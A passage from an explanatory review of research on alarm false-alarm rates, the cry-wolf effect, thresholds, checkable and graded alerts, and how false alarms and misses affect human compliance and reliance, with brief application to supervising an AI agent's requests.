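For a given PPV and given penalties, this is a straight line in $r$, so it is always lowest at one end, and she should answer either every alarm or none. With equal penalties, as in the experiment, she should answer all of them if the PPV is above 0.5 and none if it is below. At exactly 0.5, her choice doesn't affect her expected points from the alarm task, but ignoring alarms leaves more time for the other task.

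The next table gives the average share of correct decisions each policy would produce. Its last column shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm before answering every alarm becomes the better policy.

| PPV | Ignore all | Match probabilities | Answer all | Break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 58% | 30% | 2.3 |
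| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 58% | 70% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 82% | 90% | 0.11 |

Probability matching is the best policy only when all policies are equally good. If 30% of alarms are true and someone answers a random 30% of all alarms, she answers a true alarm in 9% of cases and ignores a false one in 49%, so she is right 58% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would make her right 70% of the time. Because she chooses at random, 70% of the alarms she answers are false and 30% of those she ignores are true. Matching is still more accurate than the worse of the two extremes, answering everything or ignoring everything, which may be part of its appeal to someone who isn't sure which extreme is better.

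People match probabilities in many other settings. *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017) discusses repeated choices between options that are rewarded at random with fixed probabilities. Always choosing the likelier option brings the most reward, but people often divide their choices in proportion to the odds. One proposed explanation is that they look for patterns in sequences that have none. Looking for patterns would make sense with many real alarms, because their false alerts may cluster in damp weather or after maintenance. Manzey and colleagues put their alarms in random order, so there was no pattern to find. They suspect instead that students who answered some alarms were reluctant to ignore the warnings altogether and settled on a compromise.

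Two results suggest that the cry-wolf effect in this experiment was a deliberate strategy rather than a failure of attention or trust. First, if false alarms had worn down the students' attention or trust, they should have answered fewer alarms than the points justified. Below a PPV of 0.5, they would have earned the most points by answering none, but they still answered some. Second, the differences between the groups grew from the first block to the second, with students answering the fewest alarms where most were false and nearly all of them where most were true. Fatigue or annoyance would more plausibly have reduced responses in every group.

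The fit is far from complete. In the groups with PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, where the best policy was clear, only 12 of 23 students followed it. It is also hard to explain why some students in the study by Bliss and colleagues left alarms unanswered when 75% were true, unless answering had a serious drawback for them. Meyer reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* that participants made less than optimal use of a warning system's information, whether or not it was valid. Most people probably have a rough sense of how useful an alarm is and adjust their responses in the right direction, without working out the best policy.

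Whether it is rational to ignore an alarm depends partly on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the two are rarely equally bad. If a missed fire is a thousand times as bad as a wasted walk to the storeroom, answering every alarm is right even when 99% are false. The results from the chemical plant don't justify ignoring such an alarm, because both mistakes carried the same penalty there. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring alarms a rational choice as long as misses are not dramatically worse than false alarms, but not a good choice for safety. They suspect that the equal penalties may have increased the number of ignored alarms.

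The harm from a miss may fall on other people, so a policy that is reasonable for a plant operator can be terrible for the plant's neighbours. Telling the operator to be more vigilant won't change her calculation, but changing what her employer pays her for might.

Someone who stops going to the storeroom when the alarm sounds also stops finding out whether the alarms are still mostly false. If the wiring deteriorates and fires become more likely, the PPV rises, but she has no reason to change her response until a fire spreads. The defence of ignoring alarms also fails if she can easily check them, because she is then no longer limited to answering or ignoring. In the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who could look at the underlying data rarely ignored an alarm, unless they also had a third task and only one alarm in ten was true. In that case, they ignored most alarms.

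### A stricter threshold or a better detector

Designers can raise the PPV by raising the threshold or by improving the detector, and these have very different effects. The table compares the detector from the worked example, which has a d′ of 2.93 and a base rate of 1%, to one whose d′ is 4. The comparison assumes that people respond to each PPV as the students did. Students who answered 90% or more of the alarms are counted as answering all of them, and those who ignored 90% or more are counted as answering none, except at a PPV of 0.1, where the reported average of 16% is used.

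| PPV | Alarms answered | Events detected, d′ = 2.93 | Events answered, d′ = 2.93 | Events detected, d′ = 4 | Events answered, d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 94% | 15% | 99.6% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 80% | 24% | 98% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 68% | 32% | 95% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 93% | 54% | 50% | 91% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 33% | 33% | 81% | 81% |

With the weaker detector, a stricter threshold that raises the PPV from 0.1 to 0.7 cuts the share of events detected from 94% to 54%, but more than triples the share of events that someone answers. A designer who looked only at the detector would think the stricter threshold was a serious mistake. The sensitive threshold is still the worse choice even if a miss is assumed to be more harmful, because it leads to fewer answered events and more answered false alarms.

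But the stricter threshold still leaves half the events unanswered. With the better detector, people answer 84% of events at the same PPV. At a PPV of 0.1, the better detector is almost no improvement, because people ignore most of its alarms too. If the base rate were one in 100,000 instead of one in a hundred, neither detector could reach a PPV of 0.7 without missing most events.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They are based on the assumption that responses depend only on the PPV, but a person who considered how bad a miss would be would answer more alarms when misses are worse. If a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm and everyone responded accordingly, people would answer every alarm at a PPV of 0.1, and the weaker detector would do best at its most sensitive setting. The case for a stricter threshold therefore depends largely on how much people respond to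 the stakes. Bliss found a modest effect of urgency, which suggests that they respond somewhat, but he varied a label rather than the harm itself.

The experiment also didn't test the effect of moving the threshold, because Manzey and colleagues changed the PPV by varying how common faults were. A student in the 0.1 group may have ignored alarms because most were false or because faults were rare, and the design can't separate the two. Answering an alarm also took no more than a couple of clicks. The researchers accept that this may have inflated the response at high PPVs, since doing so in a real plant usually takes much more work.

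*How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn that comes closer to the choice alert designers face. Participants received forecasts of the overnight low temperature and advice on whether to salt the roads. One version recommended salting 45 times, with 29 false alarms. Another recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms, so it gave two more correct recommendations and nine more false ones. Participants who received the second version trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and made economically worse decisions. The effect was moderate, but the share of false alarms also rose only moderately, from 64% to 68%.

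This seems to conflict with the cockpit experiment of Wickens and Colcombe, in which pilots did better with the lower threshold. The difference in PPV may explain why. Lowering the threshold in the cockpit reduced the PPV only from 78% to 72%, and the students in the chemical plant answered nearly every alarm at PPVs of 70% or more. The salting advice started from a PPV of 36%, in the range where many people leave alarms unanswered. If so, additional false alarms do little harm to compliance while most alerts are true, and much more once most are false. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. For rare dangers, most alarm systems in actual use produce more false alerts than true ones.

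For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues go further and recommend automating the response where engineers can achieve a PPV above 0.5. They see no real need for a person to decide, because people will answer nearly all of these alarms anyway. That goes too far for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, since a false alarm may then be much worse than a miss. Where the PPV is below 0.5 and misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues would require a response to every alarm, as the procedures for TCAS do.

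## The case for alerts that can be checked or graded

People who hold the third view argue that what the recipient can find out about an alert matters more than where the threshold is set. The arguments so far mostly assume that a person who hears an alert can only act on it or ignore it, and that every alert looks the same to her. Many people have more information than that. Someone who hears a smoke alarm, for example, may be able to look at a camera feed before she walks to the storeroom.

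The option to check changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that a check costs $k$, mostly in time, and always settles whether the alert is true. Ignoring an alert has an expected cost of $\text{PPV} \times C_M$, and acting on it without checking has an expected cost of $(1-\text{PPV}) \times C_{FA}$. A check costs $k$ whatever the PPV, so it is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{k}{C_M} < \text{PPV} < 1 - \frac{k}{C_{FA}}$$

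If missing a real event is 1,000 times as bad as spending the time on a check, alerts are worth checking even if only one in 500 is true. When a check takes nearly as much effort as the response, the operator may as well respond without checking. Checking therefore helps most when it takes much less effort than a full response, as when a guard can look at a screen instead of evacuating a building.

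### Checking alarms in the simulated plant

Manzey and colleagues added a check to their simulated chemical plant in a second experiment, with 80 students. The detector, the five PPVs and the points stayed the same. A student could now click a "check" button, pick the container from a list and, after two seconds, see a heat image that always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds in all, during which the student could not work on the orders for chemicals.

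In the first experiment, 12 of the 23 students with PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored at least 90% of their alarms. When students could check alarms, none of the 32 in those groups ignored that many, and only two ignored more than half. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7. Students also ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, so repeatedly checking false alarms did not discourage them, at least within the session.

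Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, where about one alarm in ten was true, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. The 98% somewhat overstates how well they judged the alarms, because ignoring every alarm at that PPV would have been right 90% of the time. But students still caught most of the faults the alarm detected. Even if every wrong decision was an ignored true alarm, they missed only around a fifth of the true ones. Students and alarm together therefore caught at least about 60% of the faulty containers, compared with around 13% when students couldn't check.

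The frequent checks at low PPVs reduced the students' output on the other task. Across the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or below, students completed an average of 60.5 orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking" and consider some of the checks wasted effort.

Checking seems less of a mistake when measured in points. The lost orders were worth about 21 points per block. If students checked nearly every alarm and some of the green lights, each check lost them between a third and half a point, whereas a wrong decision left them four points worse off than a right one. By the rule above, checking was worthwhile at PPVs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so at a PPV of 0.1 the students neither gained nor lost much by checking. This estimate is rough because it compares two different groups of students. If a miss had been even slightly worse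 than a false alarm, checking would clearly have been the better choice.

Students also used the check when the alarm was silent, so a check option can take up time even then. They checked almost none of the green lights when the NPV was 0.98 but about 40% when it was 0.93, although only one green light in fourteen missed a fault at the lower value. The same difference in NPV had no visible effect in the first experiment.

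### Why people check improbable alarms but accept probable ones

At a PPV of 0.1, a student who ignored an alarm without checking it would be wrong one time in ten, as would a student who acted on an unchecked alarm at a PPV of 0.9. Both errors carried the same penalty, so Manzey and colleagues expected students to check least often at these two extremes and most often at a PPV of 0.5.

This prediction held at 0.9 but not at 0.1. At 0.9, students most often acted without checking. In the second block, five of the 16 students did so for at least 90% of alarms, and the others did so for between 23% and 82%. At 0.1, students checked almost every alarm, so they accepted a 10% risk of needless rework but not a 10% risk of missing a fault.

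One possible reason is that students considered a miss the worse mistake despite the points, since they were supposed to be running a chemical plant. Another is that people find a mistake more excusable when it comes from following a machine's advice than from ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues mention early results from other experiments that support the second explanation but don't consider the matter settled.

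The two explanations lead to different predictions when a false alarm would do a lot of harm, as with an alert that tells an operator to shut down a production line. If people fear misses more than false alarms, they should check such an alert carefully once they understand how expensive a needless shutdown is. If they feel safer following the machine, many will shut the line down without checking, especially if the alert is usually right.

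### Longer checks and a heavier workload

The third experiment, with 60 students, made each check longer by requiring them to look at both the temperature and the pressure of a container, which took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often than before, and the drop was larger for green lights than for alarms. But only three students ignored more than 80% of their alarms, and checking was still the most common response at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7.

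They completed about 59 orders, almost exactly as many as students did in the first block of the second experiment. So the longer check had surprisingly little effect on the other task, and it may not have been disruptive enough to discourage checking.

The fourth experiment kept the eight-second check and gave another 60 students a third task, replacing the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds. At a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they acted on most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

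The rule for checking predicts this, because a busier person gives up more work for each check, so the range of PPVs at which checking is worthwhile shrinks from both ends. Students still checked more often at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, although the risk of error without a check was the same, so some of the asymmetry remained. They also became less suspicious of green lights, checking only about 9% of them at an NPV of 0.93, down from 40%.

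The return of the cry-wolf effect is a serious problem for the third view. Alarms for rare dangers often have PPVs of 0.1 or lower, and the people who receive them usually have plenty of other work. Letting people check alarms may therefore help little unless they also have time to do it. Manzey and colleagues recommend combining easy checks with a moderate workload.

### Checks that leave some doubt

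Unlike most real checks, the heat image always gave the right answer. Manzey and colleagues say they don't know how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people will use it as their students did. An experiment on computer security gives some idea of what happens when the data are harder to interpret.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test in which volunteers, mostly recruited through a university, acted as junior security analysts. Each alert flagged two logins to the same account from distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, within a suspiciously short time. The volunteers saw the time between the logins, the number of failed attempts, the type of internet provider and the probability that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network. They also had a handbook that listed typical travel times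 and gave advice on judging cases. They then decided whether to pass each alert to a senior colleague.

Each participant judged 50 alerts, plus two that tested whether they were paying attention. In one group, 25 of the 50 alerts were false (50%), and in the other, 43 were false (86%). The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the alerts were and gave no feedback during the main task. They analysed the results of 51 people.

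| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alerts that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Total time (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups did not differ reliably in how many true alerts they passed on. The second group's precision (the share of passed-on alerts that were true) was 47 percentage points lower, and its members took 40% longer.

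The second group's lower precision doesn't show that false alarms made its analysts worse at judging alerts. Precision is the PPV of the analyst's own decisions, so it depends on the base rate just as a detector's PPV does. If an analyst passes on 83% of true alerts and 21% of false ones, her precision is 80% with 25 alerts of each kind. With 7 true alerts and 43 false ones, it drops to 39% without any change in her skill. The second group's median of 33% is close to that, and its mean of 42% is slightly higher. The two groups also made almost the same share of correct decisions.

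The extra time is harder to explain, since both groups judged the same number of alerts. The researchers suggest that people who saw few true alerts never learned what one looks like. Or a false alert may take longer to judge, because the analyst has to find an innocent explanation. That would account for the whole difference if true alerts took about 8 seconds and false ones about 24, but the researchers had not compared the two times.

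The experiment provides limited evidence on detection. With only seven true alerts in the second group, a single mistake changed a person's score by 14 percentage points, and the group's mean was lower, at 69% against 78%. Participants also had to decide on every alert and had no other tasks, so they had no reason to stop answering. At most, the experiment shows that people who look at each alert can still recognise true ones when six in seven are false. The researchers cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails when 99% of messages were harmless, so a larger imbalance may make checks less reliable.

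One member of the second group reported passing on many more alerts than seemed justified, to avoid overlooking a threat. Like the students in the chemical plant, this person preferred needless work to a possible miss, but here a senior colleague had to do that work. At a precision of 33%, two of every three alerts that reached the colleague were false.

### Alerts with more than two levels

When a person has no other data to check, the alert itself can include more information. An ordinary alarm has only two levels, such as a red light and a green one, even though the detector usually has a finer measure of how strong the evidence is. A likelihood alarm conveys some of that information by using three or more levels, graded by how probable the event is. A car's collision warning that becomes louder as the time to impact runs out is graded by urgency instead.

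Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz studied graded alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. A simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to their attentional load. The study had only four participants, so it illustrates how graded alerts might help but is weak evidence that they do.

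Designers usually create the levels by keeping the sensitive threshold of an ordinary alarm and adding a higher one. Evidence above the higher threshold sets off an alarm, and evidence between the two sets off a warning. If $H_1$ and $F_1$ are the hit and false-alarm rates at the lower threshold, and $H_2$ and $F_2$ those at the higher one, a warning has a PPV of

$$\frac{b\,(H_1-H_2)}{b\,(H_1-H_2) + (1-b)(F_1-F_2)}$$

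The warnings have a lower PPV than the original alarm, and the remaining alarms have a higher one. The detector's d′ and the total number of alerts stay the same.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four levels. Its 44 students worked in the simulated chemical plant and could not check whether a container was faulty. In every group, 30 of 100 containers were faulty and the detector gave 68 alerts. Beside the light, students read that a container's molecular weight was "potentially too high" (yellow), "probably too high" (amber) or "too high" (red). The next table leaves out the green light and gives numbers of true alerts calculated from the PPVs.

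| Alarm | Light | Alerts | True alerts | PPV | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 29 | 0.43 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 0.29 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 0.50 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 0.18 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alert levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, as the number of missed faults did not fall reliably. Students did no better on the other task.

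The table shows why. With three levels, students answered every red light, but about half of the true alerts were yellow, and they ignored most of those. If they answered true and false alerts of the same colour equally often, they repaired about 16 faulty containers with two levels, 17 with three and 20 with four, while needless repairs fell from about 22 to 11 and then to 9. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the yellow lights, where ignoring an alert is more often the right decision but still leaves some faults undetected.

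Wiczorek and colleagues describe similar behaviour in an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, who used the same PPVs. Participants answered about 70% of ordinary alarms. With a graded alarm that had three levels, they answered 99% of the alarms but only 31% of the warnings. At those rates, they would have caught slightly fewer faults with the graded alarm but made far fewer needless repairs.

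#### Grading compared with a stricter threshold

A recipient who can't check an alert has to decide which levels to answer, which amounts to choosing a threshold. By the earlier rule, she should answer any level whose PPV exceeds $C_{FA}/(C_{FA}+C_M)$. With equal penalties that is 0.5, so she should answer red lights and ignore yellow ones. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the limit drops to about 0.17 and she should answer all of them, so the colours make no difference. A likelihood alarm therefore leaves part of the choice of threshold to the recipient, which is useful if she knows the stakes better than the designer did or if they change from day to day.

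The students with four levels treated yellow lights almost like green ones and answered most of the others, as if they had an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a stricter two-level alarm might work just as well as the four-level one.

Researchers at the same Berlin university later tested a strict alarm, with a PPV of 0.69, in a study with 59 participants. It led to fewer missed faults than the sensitive two-level alarm or either likelihood alarm. The strict detector itself missed more faults than the others, but participants responded to practically all of its alarms, which more than made up for the difference. Of the two likelihood alarms, only the one with four levels helped participants distinguish faulty from intact containers reliably better than the sensitive two-level alarm did.

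This is good evidence for the second view, at least where nobody can check the alerts and most people would otherwise ignore weak ones. It probably doesn't apply to very rare dangers. The strict alarm could reach a PPV of 0.69 and still detect about three-quarters of the faults only because nearly a third of the containers were faulty.

#### Grading combined with a check

A likelihood alarm has a clearer advantage when people can check alerts, because it shows them which ones to check. Wiczorek and Manzey let half of their 60 participants check. Those with an ordinary alarm checked 92% of alerts and acted on almost none without checking. Those with a three-level likelihood alarm checked the same share of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and acted on the other alarms immediately. The two groups made equally few wrong decisions on the alerts. Participants with the likelihood alarm completed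 more orders, whether or not they could check.

When people can check an alert, grading therefore helps mostly by saving time. The same could apply to the supervisor of an AI agent, who might examine doubtful requests closely and deal with clear ones at once.

Wickens and Colcombe found no such advantage for graded alerts in the cockpit. But their alert levels showed how close another aircraft would come, which is not quite the same as how likely a conflict was.

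### False alarms with a visible cause

People may also respond differently to a false alarm if they can see what set it off. Lees and Lee studied this with 64 drivers in a simulator. One group had a collision warning that was always right. Two groups had a warning that sounded 17 times in a drive of about 27 minutes, and only five of those alarms were for real hazards, a PPV of 29%. The fourth group had no warning. Half of each group searched for phrases on a touch screen while driving.

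The two unreliable systems differed in when their 12 mistaken alarms sounded. One group heard unnecessary alarms, which sounded for visible but harmless events such as a parked car adjusting its position or a car ahead slowing down to turn. The other group heard the alarms 100 metres before or after such events, so they seemed to have no cause.

Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the apparently random ones. This comparison alone is weak evidence of compliance, because a driver may brake for a turning car without any alarm. But drivers with unnecessary alarms also braked more often at these events than the other groups, who encountered the same traffic without a warning tied to it.

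When true alarms warned of four hazards that developed slowly enough for drivers to watch, those who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including the group whose alarm was always right. Those who had received random alarms slowed down less and had to swerve more often. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated their trust in the system at 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 2.5 with random alarms and 3.3 with alarms that were always right. The 3.8 and 3.3 ratings were not reliably different.

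So two alarms with the same PPV had nearly opposite effects on compliance. This casts doubt on any prediction of responses from the PPV alone, including the estimates based on the first chemical-plant experiment, in which students saw only a coloured light. Lees and Lee think that an unnecessary alarm helps drivers understand what the system reacts to. A simpler explanation is that a driver is already watching the road, so she can check an alarm with a glance. Air traffic controllers, who can see on radar which aircraft set off an alert, are in a similar position. Both explanations fit the experiment's results, and either would support Lees and Lee's advice to eliminate random false alarms before unnecessary ones.

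The results need confirmation. Each group had only 16 drivers, and Lees and Lee warn that their experiment could detect only large effects. The groups did not differ reliably in the last and most sudden hazard, when a parked car pulled out. Over months of use, drivers may also become annoyed by unnecessary alarms, even if they understand them well. The additional braking at harmless events also slowed drivers down for no reason.

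### The recipient's time

The main drawback of the third view is the time that people spend on checks. If a check takes $t$ seconds and catches every true alert, finding one event takes an average of $t/\text{PPV}$ seconds. In the intrusion experiment, where people also missed some true alerts, the group with a false-alarm share of 50% spent about 40 seconds for each true alert it passed on, and the group with a share of 86% spent about three minutes. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites estimates that up to 99% of the alerts from such systems are false. At a share of 99%, an analyst who matched the 86% group's pace of 21 seconds per alert would need more than half an hour to find one true alert, not counting the time senior colleagues spend on the false ones she passes on.

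Half an hour of checking alerts is worthwhile if it stops a serious attack, but analysts have limited time. An analyst who can spend one hour a day on alerts can check about 170, at roughly 21 seconds each. If the system produces 1,000 a day, more than four in five go unchecked, and she needs some way to decide which to check. Grading alerts by likelihood would help her start with those most likely to be real. Otherwise, the designer has to raise the threshold or improve the detector until the number of alerts fits the time available.

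## Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

The calculations so far include the time someone spends on a false alarm and the true alerts that people ignore afterwards. False alarms would do a third kind of harm if they also made people doubt the system when it is silent. After repeated false alarms from a smoke detector, someone may stop believing that a quiet detector means there is no fire, and start walking to the storeroom to check.

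If false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, a designer can weigh the two errors separately. If false alarms reduce both, a sensitive threshold loses part of its main benefit, which is that people can do other work while the system is quiet.

The worked example of the AI agent shows roughly how much this could matter. At threshold A, the agent takes about 892 of its 1,000 actions without asking, and only about one in 1,800 of those needed a person. Suppose the 99 false alarms make the person uneasy enough to inspect a tenth of those actions anyway. If each inspection takes as long as answering a false alarm and always finds a mistake if there is one, she spends almost as much time on inspections as on false alarms, and catches one more important action in every 20 runs. If she makes no such inspections at threshold B, a miss must do as much harm as about 80 false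 alarms, rather than about 40, for the two thresholds to be equally good.

### Why the two responses should be independent

Meyer's argument that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV rests on what a sensible person would do. If a check costs $k$ and always finds the event, the conditions for acting on an alarm and for checking during silence are

$$\text{PPV}\; C_M > (1-\text{PPV})\; C_{FA} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\text{NPV})\; C_M > k$$

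The first condition does not include the NPV, and the second does not include the PPV. Someone whose alarm never misses should therefore never check while it is silent, even if nine in ten of its alarms are false.

A person with only a rough impression of how good the system is might instead apply it to both alarms and silence, so that either kind of error would reduce both compliance and reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues also list a third possibility, in which the PPV affects reliance but the NPV does not affect compliance. That would make false alarms the more damaging error.

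### Equal numbers of false alarms and misses

Dixon and colleagues tested the argument on 32 undergraduates in four groups of eight. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A coloured bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds. Two boxes above the gauge gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and both numbers changed every 30 seconds. The student had to press a key when the gauge left the permitted range, which it did in half of the 80 trials, between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. The screen flashed green or red at the end of each trial to show whether the student was right.

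One group of students had no aid, and the others each had an aid that alerted them by voice when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the third gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 80 trials | – | 40 | 72 | 8 |
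| Response time on true-alarm trials | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' own d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Real failures reported | – | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Harmless trials reported as failures | – | 7% | 30% | 18% |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

The two rows of percentages are calculated from how often students agreed with the aid. The first response time is for unaided students on the corresponding trials. The table reverses the mean tracking errors given for the first two groups in the text of the technical report. The report probably swapped them, because the same text says that tracking was better with the perfect aid.

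The results for compliance fit Meyer's argument. False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to true alarms than students with the perfect aid, and slower than students with no aid, but misses did not have this effect.

The tracking results do not fit the idea that false alarms reduce only compliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only while the aid was silent. Students whose aid gave false alarms had no reason to look at the gauge then, because their aid never missed a failure, yet their tracking error was about two and a half times that of students with the perfect aid. It was also higher than that of students whose aid missed failures, though not reliably so. The researchers concluded that misses reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance and are therefore more harmful overall.

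That last conclusion depends on how one counts harm. Students whose system gave false alarms still reported 93% of the real failures, against 96% in the group with misses. The false-alarm group's lower d′ came mostly from reporting failures that hadn't happened. So they were checking the gauge rather than ignoring the alarm, though they took longer and were sometimes wrong. In a plant where an overlooked failure is much worse than a needless report, the two groups' detection would be almost equally good.

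The experiment probably also understates the harm of misses. Students whose aid missed failures caught 95% of them on their own, but failures occurred in half the trials and stayed visible for at least 18 seconds. Someone who has watched a gauge stay normal for months is unlikely to do as well.

Another possible explanation for the poor tracking is that students in the false-alarm group used the quiet seconds before each alarm to work out the permitted range, so that they could judge the alarm when it came. This would have been sensible, because their aid sounded on nine trials out of ten, always within a few seconds, and was wrong almost half the time. It would also have harmed their tracking even if they trusted the silence completely. Dixon and colleagues consider a similar explanation but point out that this group took longer to decide, whereas preparation should have made them quicker.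 However, the same students might have taken even longer without preparing. On the eight harmless trials when their aid stayed silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, almost as often as students with the perfect aid did.

With eight students per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations. The increase in response time is large enough to be convincing. The finding that misses do not affect compliance is much less certain, because the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

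### Where people look

Eye movements are a more direct sign of distrust than tracking error, because they show whether people are checking a silent system. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded the gaze of 39 student pilots, in four groups, as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures. There were ten failures in all. One imperfect aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

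| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Time looking at the ground | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before first look, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The largest differences are those expected from Meyer's argument. When an alert sounded while a pilot was busy with a target, pilots with the aid that gave mostly false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, nearly as long as pilots with no aid took to notice a failure. Pilots with the other imperfect aid looked after four seconds, but spent far more of their time watching the gauges during quiet periods.

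After looking, pilots in the first of these groups took roughly seven seconds longer to respond than those with the perfect aid. Although their aid had given few false alarms, they detected only 42% of the failures that occurred while they were busy, less than half the rate of pilots with no aid. When the pilots weren't busy, every group detected every failure, and any aid made them faster. Similarly, students in the simulated chemical plant ignored most of the improbable alarms only once they had a third task.

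Pilots whose aid gave mostly false alarms also looked at the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect aid, and Wickens and colleagues suspect that general distrust was the cause. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because these pilots' aid had also missed a failure, so some extra checking made sense. They also looked at the ground almost as much as pilots with the perfect aid did. The viewing percentages are only approximate, since the reported times for the four parts of the display add up to more than 100% in every group.

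### Results that conflict

In the cockpit experiment that Wickens later ran with Colcombe, pilots tracked better with the lower alert threshold, so the benefit of fewer misses apparently outweighed the additional interruptions. With the ordinary two-level alert, pilots at the lower threshold also took longer to respond to conflicts that the alert had missed, which suggests that they relied more on silence to mean there was no conflict. Tracking improved less with spoken alerts than with visual ones, which Wickens and Colcombe link to sounds being more likely to interrupt.

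This experiment can't show whether false alarms harm reliance, because the lower threshold both added false alarms and reduced misses. But a designer who moves a threshold always changes both. If false alarms reduced reliance in the cockpit, having fewer misses more than offset this, at least while most alerts were true.

Wiczorek and colleagues separated the two errors more cleanly. They showed 60 students blurred images of nine digits and asked whether one was a 3. Before each image, a red or green light showed whether the system had detected a 3. Two groups had systems with an NPV of 0.90 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. The other two had systems with a PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95.

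The difference in PPV had a large effect on reliance, but the difference in NPV had no reliable effect on compliance. With a PPV of 0.95, a green light made students less willing to report a 3, as it should have. With a PPV of 0.75, it made no detectable difference, although green lights were right just as often. These students ignored useful information because of errors in a different signal. The researchers later found the same pattern in response times, but not in students' ratings of their own confidence.

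The students seem to have trusted the whole system less because of its false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people consider how likely the system is to detect a threat when they decide whether to trust a green light. This doesn't explain the result, because the system with the lower PPV detected slightly more of the threats, about 92% compared with 89%.

In an experiment by Rice (2009), cited by Wiczorek and colleagues, people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that gave either false alarms or misses. False alarms had a large harmful effect on compliance and a smaller one on reliance, and misses had the reverse pattern. By contrast, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), a study of 88 participants, found that false alarms affected compliance but not reliance.

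The chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the best evidence against a general effect of false alarms on reliance. Students whose alarm system had a PPV of only 0.1 and an NPV of 0.98 checked almost none of the green lights, while those with a PPV of 0.3 and an NPV of 0.93 checked about 40% of them. If false alarms always undermined trust in silence, the first group should have checked more. Because the PPV and NPV varied together, the larger effect of misses could hide a small effect of false alarms, but that effect can't have been large in a group that hardly checked at all.

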